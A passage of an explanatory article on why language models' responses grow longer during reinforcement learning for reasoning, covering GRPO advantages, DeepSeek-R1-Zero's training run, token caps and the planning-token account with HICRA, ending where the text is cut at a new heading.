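# Why responses grow longer when language models are trained to reason, and whether the growth shows learned decomposition

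## How reasoning models are trained and what response length measures

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first well-known examples, and most of the industry soon adopted the same method. Developers take a model that already produces fluent text, give it problems whose answers a computer can check, and use reinforcement learning to make responses that end in a correct answer more likely. During training, responses often grow from a few hundred tokens to several thousand. Some researchers interpret this growth as a sign that the model has learned to break hard problems into parts and check its own work. Others attribute much of it to the mathematics of the training procedure.

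### From a base model to a checked answer

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. The first and largest stage of training produces a base model, which does little more than predict the next token from the tokens before it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, notes that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue the pattern by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. It needs further training to learn to answer the question.

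A language model writes a response one token at a time, adding each token to the text before predicting the next, until it generates a special end-of-response token. Nobody sets the length in advance, so a response runs long when the end-of-response token stays improbable. Developers do set an outer limit, the token cap, mainly to use their hardware efficiently, and the software cuts off any response that reaches it. Caps have risen steeply. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the training method explained below, used a cap of 1,024 tokens. A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, gave caps of 32,768 and then 65,536 tokens for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model whose lengthening responses started the debate.

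Nearly all of those tokens belong to the chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the final answer. Researchers first got models to write this text by placing a few worked examples before the question, and soon found that adding "Let's think step by step" could be enough. Reasoning models write it without either prompt, usually between markers that separate it from the answer. Because the answer is short, response length roughly measures the length of the chain of thought. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) tracked reasoning and answer length separately in a model that reasons about an optimization problem and then writes a program to solve it. The reasoning grew longer during training, while the program stayed about the same length.

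The training signal is a verifiable reward, a score that a program computes by checking the final answer against a rule. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20. It writes its working and puts its answer in a box, and a short script gives a reward of 1 if the boxed number is 77 and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the check is usually a set of tests that the code must pass. DeepSeek added a second reward for placing the reasoning between the right markers but did not grade the reasoning itself, so a response that reached 77 through two errors that cancel out would get the same reward as a careful one.

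Older training from human feedback scored responses with a learned model of human preferences. Lambert notes that responses grew longer there too, for marginal gains in the preference rankings. The preference model gave longer answers higher scores. A rule that only checks whether the final answer matches the correct one gives no credit for length, so growth under verifiable rewards must have another explanation.

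### One GRPO update

The usual method for this training is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) calls it a natural default for verifiable rewards. An update starts with the current model writing a group of responses to one question. The responses differ because the software samples each token from the model's probabilities. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and *DeepSeek-R1* sampled 16, but four are enough to follow the calculation.

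Suppose the checker finds the first two responses correct and the last two wrong, so that the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. GRPO turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage $A_i$, which measures how much better or worse a response did than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of responses in the group. The mean is 0.5, and subtracting it leaves +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5. For the standard deviation, square these four numbers (0.25 each), average them (0.25) and take the square root, which gives 0.5. That is the version of the formula in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). Dividing by it yields advantages of +1, +1, −1, −1. (Software that applies the usual small-sample correction gets ±0.87, with the same signs.)

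GRPO then gives every token of a response that response's advantage. The update makes each token more likely to appear after the text that preceded it if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. This includes the stopping token, if the response has one, so training acts directly on when the model stops. GRPO limits how much an update gains from moving any one probability, and in its standard form it also penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. Trainers must also average the tokens' contributions into a single loss, and one disputed point is whether to divide each response's share by its length.

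Each response's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group. If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones get about −0.58 each. If all the responses are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model has no differences to learn from. For this reason, Lambert reports, many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

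The advantage also does not distinguish between the parts of a response. If 600 of the 900 tokens in a correct response went into a detour that had no bearing on the answer, all 900 still get +1. A sensible plan at the start of a wrong response gets −1, as does the mistake that made the response wrong. This partly evens out over thousands of questions, because helpful text appears more often in correct responses than in wrong ones. But the method reinforces any text that tends to accompany correct answers, and some of that text may not help produce them.

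Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method, trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict from each point in an unfinished response what reward will follow. PPO uses these predictions to help compute each token's advantage. GRPO replaces the second model with the group average, which saves memory and avoids the need for these predictions. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that they are especially hard to make for long responses, which may later revise or contradict their beginnings.

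Training recipes have since become more elaborate. For several 2026 models, developers used extensive reinforcement learning to train separate specialists, for example in mathematics or programming, and then merged their skills into one final model. Because these recipes still include reinforcement learning, the question of why responses lengthen still applies.

### Decomposition, subgoals, checks and changes of approach

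Decomposition means splitting a problem into smaller problems whose solutions combine into the answer. It describes how a solution works, which a reader can't see directly in the text of a chain of thought. The reader can look for subgoal setting, which is text that states an intermediate result to reach. Verification is text that checks a result already obtained, and backtracking is text that abandons one approach and starts another. Researchers often group verification and backtracking together as "self-reflection" and measure it by counting words such as "wait".

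These definitions are close to those Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. The researchers had a second language model count how often each behaviour occurred in each response. They also tracked backward chaining, which is reasoning from the desired result back to the starting point.

An invented solution shows the differences. The problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both.

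| Text of the response | What the text does |
|---|---|
| "I could list them: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 …" | Starts a first approach |
| "That will take too long, and I might skip one. I'll count multiples instead." | Backtracking |
| "I need the number of multiples of 3, of 5 and of 15." | Subgoal setting |
| "There are 33, 20 and 6." | Solves the smaller problems |
| "Multiples of 15 are in both of the first two counts, so I take them out twice: 33 + 20 − 12 = 41." | Combines the results |
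| "Test the rule on 1 to 15: 5 + 3 − 2 = 6. The list there is 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, which is six numbers." | Verification |
| "The answer is 41." | Final answer |

The decomposition runs from the third row to the fifth. Without the third row, the solution would still decompose the problem, so a count of stated subgoals can miss decomposition. It can also count decomposition that never happened, as when a response announces three subgoals and then guesses. Counts of verification have the same weakness. A response can say "let me check" and then merely copy out the previous line, and it can also check a result without using the phrase. Gandhi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on a number puzzle called Countdown. Late in training, the model largely stopped remarking that a result was too high and just tried one combination after another until one fitted.

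### Why length alone cannot tell which was learned

The invented response could double in length in several ways. It might split the count of multiples into smaller cases, test the rule again on a different range, include another dead end before the good approach, or repeat the same test five times. All these versions end in 41 and earn a reward of 1, and in otherwise identical groups all their tokens get the same advantage. A graph of average length would show the same rise for each.

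In real training runs, responses can grow through both exploration and repetition, which a length curve alone can't distinguish. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) found that longer responses passed through more distinct reasoning states, with a correlation above 0.96 between length and the number of states. Accuracy also improved. These results alone are good evidence for exploration, but in the same runs the share of states that were new tended to fall as responses grew. The paper concludes that the model was filling part of the extra length with repetition.

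*Reinforcement Learning with Visually Attributable On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper on training models to answer questions about images, warns that a model may also pass more checks simply by listing more candidate answers, which makes its response longer. The model trained in that paper improved while its response length stayed roughly level, so better scores do not always require longer responses. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median responses of Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B became shorter during training.

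Gandhi and colleagues tested whether extra tokens help regardless of their content, by giving the model more computation before it answers. They used the Countdown puzzle and Llama-3.2-3B, a model that had improved little under reinforcement learning. Before that training, they fine-tuned one copy on solutions that contained backtracking, verification and the other behaviours, and another on chains of placeholder tokens of the same length. After reinforcement learning, the first copy matched the stronger Qwen model, which reached about 60%. The second reached roughly 30–35%, about the same as Llama without the initial fine-tuning. This is evidence from one puzzle and one small model, but it suggests that the content of the extra tokens matters.

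Average length also combines very different kinds of responses. In a run that *Residual Advantage* (2026) describes, correct responses stayed below about 4,000 tokens on average, while wrong ones climbed to between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the cap. The overall average would hide the fact that most of the growth came from wrong responses, although the gap was probably wider because the reward penalized length only in correct responses. The cap also complicates the comparison because it cuts off long responses before they reach an answer. *SortedRL* (2026) gives this as part of the reason longer responses tended to score lower.

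Average response length also depends on which problems the model is trained on. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared ways of selecting training problems, including one that dropped problems the model had already solved. Under that method, average length rose sharply late in training. The paper attributes the rise to the remaining problems being too hard, since a model tends to write until it nears the length limit when it can't solve a problem. The average can therefore rise even if the model responds to each problem just as it did before.

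### The dispute

*DeepSeek-R1* presents the growth as learned reflection and a search through alternative solutions, and later work finds planning emerging in it. Critics offer different explanations. Some attribute the growth to how trainers average the loss, particularly the effect on wrong answers. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, point out that length changes very differently under different training algorithms. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a "length inertia" in which responses keep growing even on questions the model already answers correctly at the first attempt. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) finds similar growth on problems that were solved from the start, but interprets it more favorably, as habits that help on hard problems carrying over to easy ones. These accounts can all be partly true, and a length curve is compatible with every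 one of them. Deciding how much each explains requires evidence on whether the added text contains subgoals and checks or repetition, whether more checking corrects wrong answers or mostly confirms the answers the model already had, and whether accuracy changes when responses are made shorter or longer by other means.

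## The case that longer responses show learned deliberation

DeepSeek interprets the growth as learned deliberation. The reward gave no credit for length, so the extra text was presumably helping the model reach correct answers. On this view, the model learned to check results, reconsider doubtful steps and try other approaches before committing to an answer.

The main evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without first fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning. The company's better-known model, R1, is less useful as evidence because it may have learned to imitate the examples it was first fine-tuned on, which human annotators and another model had rewritten in a conversational, first-person style.

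### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero training run

DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that DeepSeek skipped the usual first stage, fine-tuning on written solutions, because human solutions often leave out reflection and checking, and imitating them might limit what the model tried. DeepSeek prompted the model to give its reasoning and then an answer, without advising it how to reason. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each.

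Over the run, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (Some comparisons, including the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* by Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), use an earlier figure of 71.0%.) Average response length on the training questions rose steadily over the same period, from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

The largest gains came on hard problems. DeepSeek tracked accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. On levels 1 to 3, the model quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. On level 4 it went from about 78% to 95%, and on level 5 from about 55% to 90%. Deliberation would produce this pattern, since in a hard problem there is more to check and there are more ways to go wrong. But almost any other improvement would produce it too, because accuracy on the easy problems had little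 room to rise.

DeepSeek also looked for signs of reflection in the text. Three people proposed words that might signal it, which the researchers merged into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose 5- to 7-fold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek concluded that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages.

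The best-known example comes from an intermediate version of the model. The task is to find the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$, where $a>1$. The model squares both sides twice and gets a fourth-degree equation. After some lines that DeepSeek leaves out, it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back to the original equation. This is weak evidence that reflection helps, because the printed lines contain no mistake for the model to catch. The fourth-degree equation is correct, and it factors into two quadratics from which the solution follows. After the interruption, the model squares both sides again, and the excerpt stops before it reaches an answer.

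In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) independently compared the average length in characters of responses from DeepSeek-V3-Base and the finished R1-Zero to 500 MATH questions, leaving out any that were cut off.

| Type of response | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |
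| Not in the required format | 881 | 7,870 | 8.9 times |

Correct responses grew by the same factor as incorrect ones. This supports DeepSeek's case because it means the growth did not come only from long failed attempts. R1-Zero also solved many questions that the base model got wrong. These were probably harder, and adding them to the correct group would raise its average length even if no individual response had grown. But this effect must be small, because the base model's incorrect responses averaged 1,039 characters, while R1-Zero's correct responses averaged 4,965.

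The eightfold increase in text shown in the table could by itself explain the 5- to 7-fold rise in reflective words, if DeepSeek counted occurrences without dividing by the amount of text. The comparison is rough because the two measurements used different units and methods. Still, the list includes "but" and "however", which turn up in any long stretch of prose. The record for "wait" is better evidence. Eight times as much text can't make a nearly absent word common, so something about the model's writing did change, even though the base model sometimes wrote such phrases before any reinforcement learning.

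### How a reward for correct answers can favor long ones

A reward that ignores length can still make responses longer if the longer ones are more often correct. Suppose the model answers one question eight times. Four responses are short, and one of them is correct. Four are long, and three of them are correct. The average reward is 4/8, or 0.5. Subtracting it leaves each correct response with +0.5 and each wrong one with −0.5, so the totals are:

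$$\text{short: } 0.5 - 3 \times 0.5 = -1 \qquad \text{long: } 3 \times 0.5 - 0.5 = +1$$

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, here 0.5, which doubles both totals without changing their signs. On balance, the update makes the long responses more likely and the short ones less likely, even though the checker did not score length.

The same result holds in general. Let $p$ be the probability that the model writes a long response, and let $q_L$ and $q_S$ be the chances that a long and a short response are correct. The expected reward $R$ and its slope are:

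$$R = p\,q_L + (1-p)\,q_S \qquad \frac{dR}{dp} = q_L - q_S$$

In the example, the slope is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Training that increases the expected reward will raise $p$ if long responses are more accurate. If short responses were more accurate, the same training would make responses shorter, so the argument is compatible with runs in which responses shrank.

All eight responses answer the same question, so an easier problem can't explain why the long ones are more accurate. Incorrect responses are longer than correct ones in the table above, but that table pools 500 questions, so the two results don't conflict. Liu and colleagues suggest that hard questions require longer responses and also produce more wrong answers, which would make incorrect responses longer on average. Longer responses could still be more accurate on any single question.

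Some evidence suggests that length does grow in this way. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that omits division by response length and by the standard deviation, both of which they consider sources of bias. Response length still rose along with the reward.

The argument doesn't establish why the long responses were more accurate. In them, the model might have caught an error by checking its work, written out arithmetic that it did in a single step in the short responses, or split the problem into parts. Training would reinforce the long responses in every case.

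On this account, the pressure toward length disappears as short responses become as reliable as long ones, because $q_L - q_S$ shrinks to zero. Rewarded deliberation can therefore explain growth on problems that the model still sometimes gets wrong, but it can't directly explain growth on problems that the model always solves.

### Later training runs

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, found the same lengthening with a different setup, which makes it less likely that the growth came from some detail of one company's run. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, using PPO instead of GRPO and rewarding only correct answers, with no separate reward for format. Reward and response length rose at all four sizes. The largest model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, against 47.0% for a model that DeepSeek had trained from the same base, and needed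 about a tenth as many training steps. *Recent reasoning research*, a review in the AI newsletter Interconnects, calls this the first thorough replication in which a base model's responses grew substantially, though it considers talk of "aha moments" overblown. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found a notable increase in response length in nine of ten base models trained with GRPO, although self-reflection did not become more frequent in most of the Qwen2.5 models.

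Hu and colleagues set the discount factor to 1 and report that lower values shortened responses and made it hard to improve the model's performance. The discount factor reduces the value of a reward for each token that separates it from the token being trained. With a factor of 0.999, a reward 1,000 tokens away is worth about 0.37 of its full value, which puts long responses at a disadvantage.

The other setting is the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that PPO usually subtracts this penalty at every token, so the total can build up over a long response and keep length from increasing. When Hu and colleagues removed the penalty, their 7-billion-parameter model scored higher on average and its responses grew more. Both results fit the deliberation account, in which long responses are useful and standard settings suppress them, but they don't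 identify what drives the growth once these restraints are gone.

Hu and colleagues also looked for reflection. They classed a response as reflective if it contained "wait", "recheck", "retry", "alternatively" or "however". Throughout training, correct reflective responses were longer than the average response. This is weak evidence of deliberation, because a longer response is more likely to contain one of these words even if the model places them at random.

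Around step 680, the reward, the average length of all responses and the average length of correct reflective responses all suddenly began to rise faster. Hu and colleagues read responses from before and after that step, and the later ones seemed to contain more pronounced reflection. Their reading was informal, however, and they say the change needs further investigation. In the largest model, though, response length fluctuated noticeably while the reward kept rising.

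Liu and colleagues inspected Open-Reasoner-Zero's code and found that it divides each response's loss by the response's length, although the standard PPO formula does not. Because this division is the main technical explanation for the growth in response length, the run can't separate its effects from the benefits of deliberation.

In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a loss without this feature. They divided the loss by the total number of tokens in the group of responses, so a token had the same weight in a long response as in a short one. They gave no reward or penalty for length. Their 7-billion-parameter model had already learned to write long chains of thought, because DeepSeek had fine-tuned it on R1's output. Chen and colleagues first trained it on mathematics with a cap of 8,000 tokens. Accuracy fell as the model compressed its reasoning to fit the cap,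 then recovered over 1,000 to 2,000 steps.

They then raised the cap to 16,000 tokens. Within 500 steps, the average response grew from about 4,000 tokens to about 6,500, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%. Both then leveled off. Raising the cap again, to 24,000 and then 32,000, had a similar effect. This is some of the better evidence for learned deliberation, because length and accuracy moved together and the average length settled far below the cap.

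Other results from the same project make this evidence harder to interpret. The model had scored 55.5% on AIME 2024 before this training, and by the end of the first stage it was back to roughly that accuracy with shorter reasoning, so some of its original text was evidently dispensable. A run that started with a cap of 24,000 tokens gained very little, so room for long responses was not enough by itself. All the schedules that Chen and colleagues compared ended at 24,000 tokens, so none shows how much the model would have improved in another 500 steps at 8,000. And since the model had already learned long reasoning by imitation, its responses may have grown in the second stage partly because it was returning to its earlier behavior.

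### The doubled token cap

DeepSeek made a similar change while training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, doubling the cap from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at step 8,200. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this caused accuracy and response length to jump at that step. Elsewhere it describes the growth in length as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", which is hard to reconcile with a jump that followed an increase in the cap.

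The change can't account for the whole rise, because nearly four-fifths of the training took place under the original cap and responses were lengthening throughout. It does affect how to interpret the last part of the run, including the spikes in "wait". DeepSeek places these after step 8,000, and the cap rose at step 8,200, so the higher cap may have contributed to them. If the first spikes came before the change, something else must have started them, but "after step 8,000" is not precise enough to show which came first.

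Zhang and colleagues note that a response earns no reward when the length cap cuts it off before its answer, even if its reasoning was sound until then. Training therefore discourages such responses whenever others in the group are correct. A solution that needed 40,000 tokens could not earn the reward for a correct answer until DeepSeek raised its cap after step 8,200.

Part of the jump in length may have come from the higher cap alone. If one response in twenty was reaching the old cap, letting those responses continue to the new one could have raised the average by up to about 1,600 tokens (0.05 × 32,768) without the model learning anything new.

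The jump may mean that the old cap had been holding back useful reasoning, and that accuracy rose because the model could now finish long solutions and receive credit for them, much as AceReason-Nemotron improved when its cap was raised. This interpretation supports DeepSeek's account. Alternatively, a model may tend to use whatever length it is allowed, in which case the extra length reflects the cap more than what the problems required.

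The rise in accuracy favors the first interpretation, unless it came only from letting long test responses finish. DeepSeek limited responses to 32,768 tokens in its benchmark tests. If the same limit applied to the AIME tests during training, the longer allowance can't have raised the scores directly, and the model must have improved in some other way.

Other projects also give reason to doubt that models simply lengthen their responses to whatever the cap allows. According to Zhang and colleagues' survey, the average response settled at about 9,000 tokens under a cap of 24,000 in the Light-R1 project, and at about 5,000 under a cap of 16,000 in DAPO. A minority of responses could still have reached the cap, particularly on problems the model couldn't solve. To separate the two interpretations for R1-Zero, DeepSeek would have had to train two copies of the model from step 8,200, one with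 the old cap and one with the new, and compare the accuracy and content of their responses.

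## The case that longer responses show emerging planning

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, give a more specific account than DeepSeek's. They argue that a model first learns to carry out single steps reliably, such as arithmetic and substitution, and that most further improvement then has to come from better strategy. In their account, responses grow because the model considers more strategies and writes about them. "Aha moments" and growing length would then both be signs that the model is learning better strategy.

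On this account, base models learn to plan from many human-written solutions, in which people choose an approach and then work through it. Reinforcement learning then brings out this structure because planning helps the model reach correct answers.

### How planning tokens are identified

Wang and colleagues divide the tokens of a response into planning tokens and execution tokens. Planning tokens belong to phrases that steer the solution through deduction ("we can use the fact that"), branching ("let's try a different approach") or backtracking ("but the problem mentions that"). Execution tokens are all the rest, including calculations, substitutions and formatting.

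To avoid choosing the phrases by hand, they extracted them from a large collection of successful solutions. They took every run of three to five words, used a language model to represent each one's meaning as a list of numbers, and clustered phrases with similar meanings. They then ranked the clusters by the share of solutions containing at least one of their phrases and kept the top 20%. The idea is that a phrase like "let's consider the case" suits many different problems, while the details of a calculation vary.

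The published list includes "let's formulate a plan" and "break down the problem", but also single words such as "so", "but", "now" and "wait", which the procedure's three-word minimum should have excluded. Wang and colleagues removed 30% of the phrases at random and found that their main curves kept the same shape, so the results don't depend on a few particular phrases. But a random 70% of the list has much the same mix of phrases and single words as the full list, so the test can't show that the phrases mark planning.

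Other work supports some division of this kind. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) grouped tokens by how the model's uncertainty about them changed during training, and the groups corresponded roughly to execution, logic and thinking. Capitalized "Wait" fell into the logic group and lowercase "wait" into the thinking group, so the same word can behave differently depending on where it appears.

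Deduction, branching and backtracking differ from subgoal setting, although the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes the planning that Wang and colleagues found as "high-level problem decomposition". The frequency filter also tends to miss subgoals, since a subgoal usually names something specific to one problem. In the earlier counting example, the model sets its subgoals by writing "I need the number of multiples of 3, of 5 and of 15." That sentence contains no phrase from the list, so all of it would count as execution. The only match in the whole solution is the "so" that introduces the final subtraction. Real responses use more stock phrases than this invented one, and some phrases on the list do announce a decomposition. But Wang and colleagues pool those phrases with all the others, so only a direct count of subgoals could show whether subgoals became more common.

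### The two phases

Wang and colleagues tracked both kinds of token during the training of eight models, some of which also take images as input. In the first phase, the perplexity of execution tokens dropped steeply and then leveled off. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A value of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The drop shows that the models became more confident in their calculations, but not that the calculations were right.

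In the second phase, the planning phrases become more varied. Wang and colleagues measure this with semantic entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is phrase $k$'s share of all planning phrases. If a batch of responses contains 20 planning phrases, with "let's denote" appearing 14 times and "we can use", "let me verify" and "another approach" twice each, the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy is about 1.36 bits. If each phrase appears five times in a batch later in training, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four phrases.

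Writing twice as many phrases in the old proportions (28, 4, 4 and 4) would leave the entropy at 1.36. Entropy therefore has an advantage over a raw count of reflective words, which rises whenever responses get longer. But it doesn't measure what the phrases do. If the three rarer phrases were "wait", "but" and "so", the entropy would rise by the same amount. More varied wording could also raise it, because two ways of proposing a new approach can count as two phrases.

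In the Qwen models, semantic entropy rose steadily, along with response length and accuracy, but the calculations that followed any given planning phrase did not become more varied. The new variety was therefore concentrated in the planning phrases, as the account predicts.

Not every model went through both phases. The first phase was short or missing in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in the two vision-language models and in a Llama model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on long reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B-Base never reached the second phase. It became more confident in its calculations, then stopped improving and eventually got worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the stronger models already had the basic skills, and that Llama-3.1-8B-Base settled on simple strategies too early. Both explanations are plausible, but if a model can skip the first phase or never reach the second, the two-phase account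 makes few firm predictions.

### Planning errors and other errors

Wang and colleagues also studied failed responses. They read some, listed four possible causes of failure, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose one for each response. They then sorted the failures into planning errors, such as flawed logic or an unsuitable approach, and other errors, such as miscalculations. Planning errors fell more than other errors in every model they analyzed.

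This is better evidence of improved strategy than the phrase counts, because it measures the model's mistakes rather than its wording. However, because the comparison uses numbers of errors, planning errors could fall further simply because they were more common at the start, even if training reduced both kinds at the same rate. For example, halving 60 planning errors and 20 others removes 30 and 10. GPT-4o was also instructed to count conceptual mistakes as planning failures, so a model that had only learned to apply a theorem correctly might appear to plan better.

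In Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the other errors did not decrease, which doesn't fit well with the view that models master execution first. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's calculations may have improved while its poor strategies still led to wrong answers. The grading could also have hidden such an improvement, because GPT-4o had to pick one main cause for each wrong answer. It might label a response with a bad plan and a bad calculation a planning error early in training, then label the same miscalculation an execution error once the model's plan was sound.

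### Extra weight for planning tokens

If strategy is what limits the model, GRPO may be inefficient, since it gives every token in a response the same advantage. Wang and colleagues therefore designed Hierarchy-Aware Credit Assignment (HICRA), which changes the advantage $A$ of each planning token and leaves execution tokens alone:

$$A_{\text{HICRA}} = A + \alpha\,|A|, \qquad \alpha = 0.2$$

HICRA rewards planning tokens more than other tokens when the answer is right and penalizes them less when it is wrong. They get +1.2 in a correct response with an advantage of +1, and −0.8 in a wrong response with an advantage of −1.

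The table gives accuracy in percent on four mathematics benchmarks, with GRPO's score before HICRA's.

| Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Minerva | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.5 → 73.1 | 60.0 → 65.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 72.7 → 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Adaptive | 63.1 → 65.9 | 58.8 → 62.1 | 45.2 → 46.3 | 55.6 → 59.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.9 → 31.0 | 23.8 → 27.6 | 38.9 → 42.5 | 45.8 → 48.1 |
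| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 16.3 → 18.8 | 11.4 → 14.8 | 36.8 → 38.6 | 41.9 → 45.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.9 → 8.3 | 0.5 → 0.8 | 27.2 → 25.8 | 20.3 → 21.2 |

When two further benchmarks are included, HICRA beat GRPO in 27 of 30 comparisons. Two of the three losses were on Llama, and Wang and colleagues conclude that HICRA needs a model that can already carry out its plans reliably. The gains are consistent but mostly modest. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so Qwen3-4B-Instruct's gain of 4.6 points means it solved between one and two more problems on average. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which gave planning tokens no special weight, matched HICRA's scores exactly on four of the six benchmarks. It used a different training setup, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that similar scores are possible without HICRA.

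As a side effect, the formula also favors planning phrases that have no apparent connection with success. Suppose a planning phrase appears once in a correct response and once in a wrong one. Under GRPO, its advantages of +1 and −1 cancel. Under HICRA, they add up to 1.2 − 0.8 = +0.4, and the phrase becomes more likely. With advantages of this size, HICRA discourages a phrase only if it appears more than 1.5 times as often in wrong responses as in correct ones.

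This case may be common. *STRIDE* (2026) examined words at points where the model was uncertain what to write next, many of which expressed transitions, checks or doubts. Words that appeared in both correct and wrong responses were about equally frequent in each. Softening the penalty is still reasonable in one respect, since a sensible plan can fail because of a later arithmetic slip. But Wang and colleagues report that HICRA produces more varied planning phrases than GRPO, and part of that difference may come from phrases that HICRA protected rather than phrases that proved useful.

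A control that adds $\alpha|A|$ to the same number of randomly chosen tokens could help separate these effects. If accuracy rose as much as it does with HICRA, the benefit would come from the generally gentler treatment of wrong responses. Wang and colleagues compared HICRA with ordinary GRPO and with a bonus for varied tokens, neither of which tests this. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) ran a similar control for its own method, comparing its token weighting with random weights.

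An outside test gave HICRA modest support. *Auxiliary Clues Aware's Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) found that a model trained with HICRA scored 24.3 on a geometry benchmark, slightly better than a model with only supervised fine-tuning. Giving extra weight to tokens about the image worked about as well, at 24.8, and the paper's own method reached 31.7. Emphasizing the tokens the model was most uncertain about reached only 17.6, worse than no reinforcement learning. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that fewer than 10% of such tokens were planning tokens.

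### Whether planning explains the length

The evidence linking planning to length is a correlation between two curves that rise during the same training runs. In their paper, Wang and colleagues call the growth in length "highly consistent" with more varied strategies. On their project page, they call better performance with longer outputs "a direct result of better planning", which is a stronger claim than the data support.

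More varied strategies don't necessarily make responses longer. A model could choose a different strategy for each problem and follow it straight to the answer, which would give high semantic entropy and short responses. Variety adds length only if the model discusses or tries several strategies in the same response. The training setup may also have contributed to the growth. Wang and colleagues doubled the token cap from 16,000 to 32,000 whenever more than 20% of responses reached it, and the way GRPO averages the loss may favor long responses.

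One of Wang and colleagues' own experiments shows that length can grow without better reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with GRPO plus a bonus for uncertainty about the next token, which encourages more varied wording throughout the response. Responses grew out of control while accuracy stalled. The model scored 57.4% on 500 MATH problems, against 77.6% for ordinary GRPO and 55.6% before any training, though it did better than GRPO on one benchmark, AMC23 (50.3% against 46.7%). Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to encourage variety only in planning. It is also a reason to be cautious about inferring exploration from length. *Hierarchical Credit Assignment for RLVR on Fused Gromov-Wasserstein Geometry* (2026) makes this inference when it takes longer responses as a sign that its method encourages more diverse reasoning.

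New strategies can even make solutions shorter. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, a small model learned to reduce strings of letters by fixed rules, and a program could check every move. At first, the model mostly applied one rule at a time. Around iteration 5,000 of reinforcement learning, it increasingly combined them. For example, if one rule turned "ae" into "c" and another turned "bc" into "a", the model would rewrite "bae" as "a" in a single move. By about iteration 12,500, combined moves outnumbered single ones. This fits the order Wang and colleagues propose, in which basic skills come first and strategies later, and here the strategies can be observed directly.

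However, the combined moves saved space. The harder problems did not fit within the 256-token limit if the model applied one rule at a time, so it needed shortcuts to earn the reward. In the same paper, similar shortcuts appeared when Qwen3-4B was trained to simplify logic circuits under a tight limit. Strategy can therefore improve while solutions get shorter, at least when the limit is tight.

### When a reward for the answer can teach the right steps

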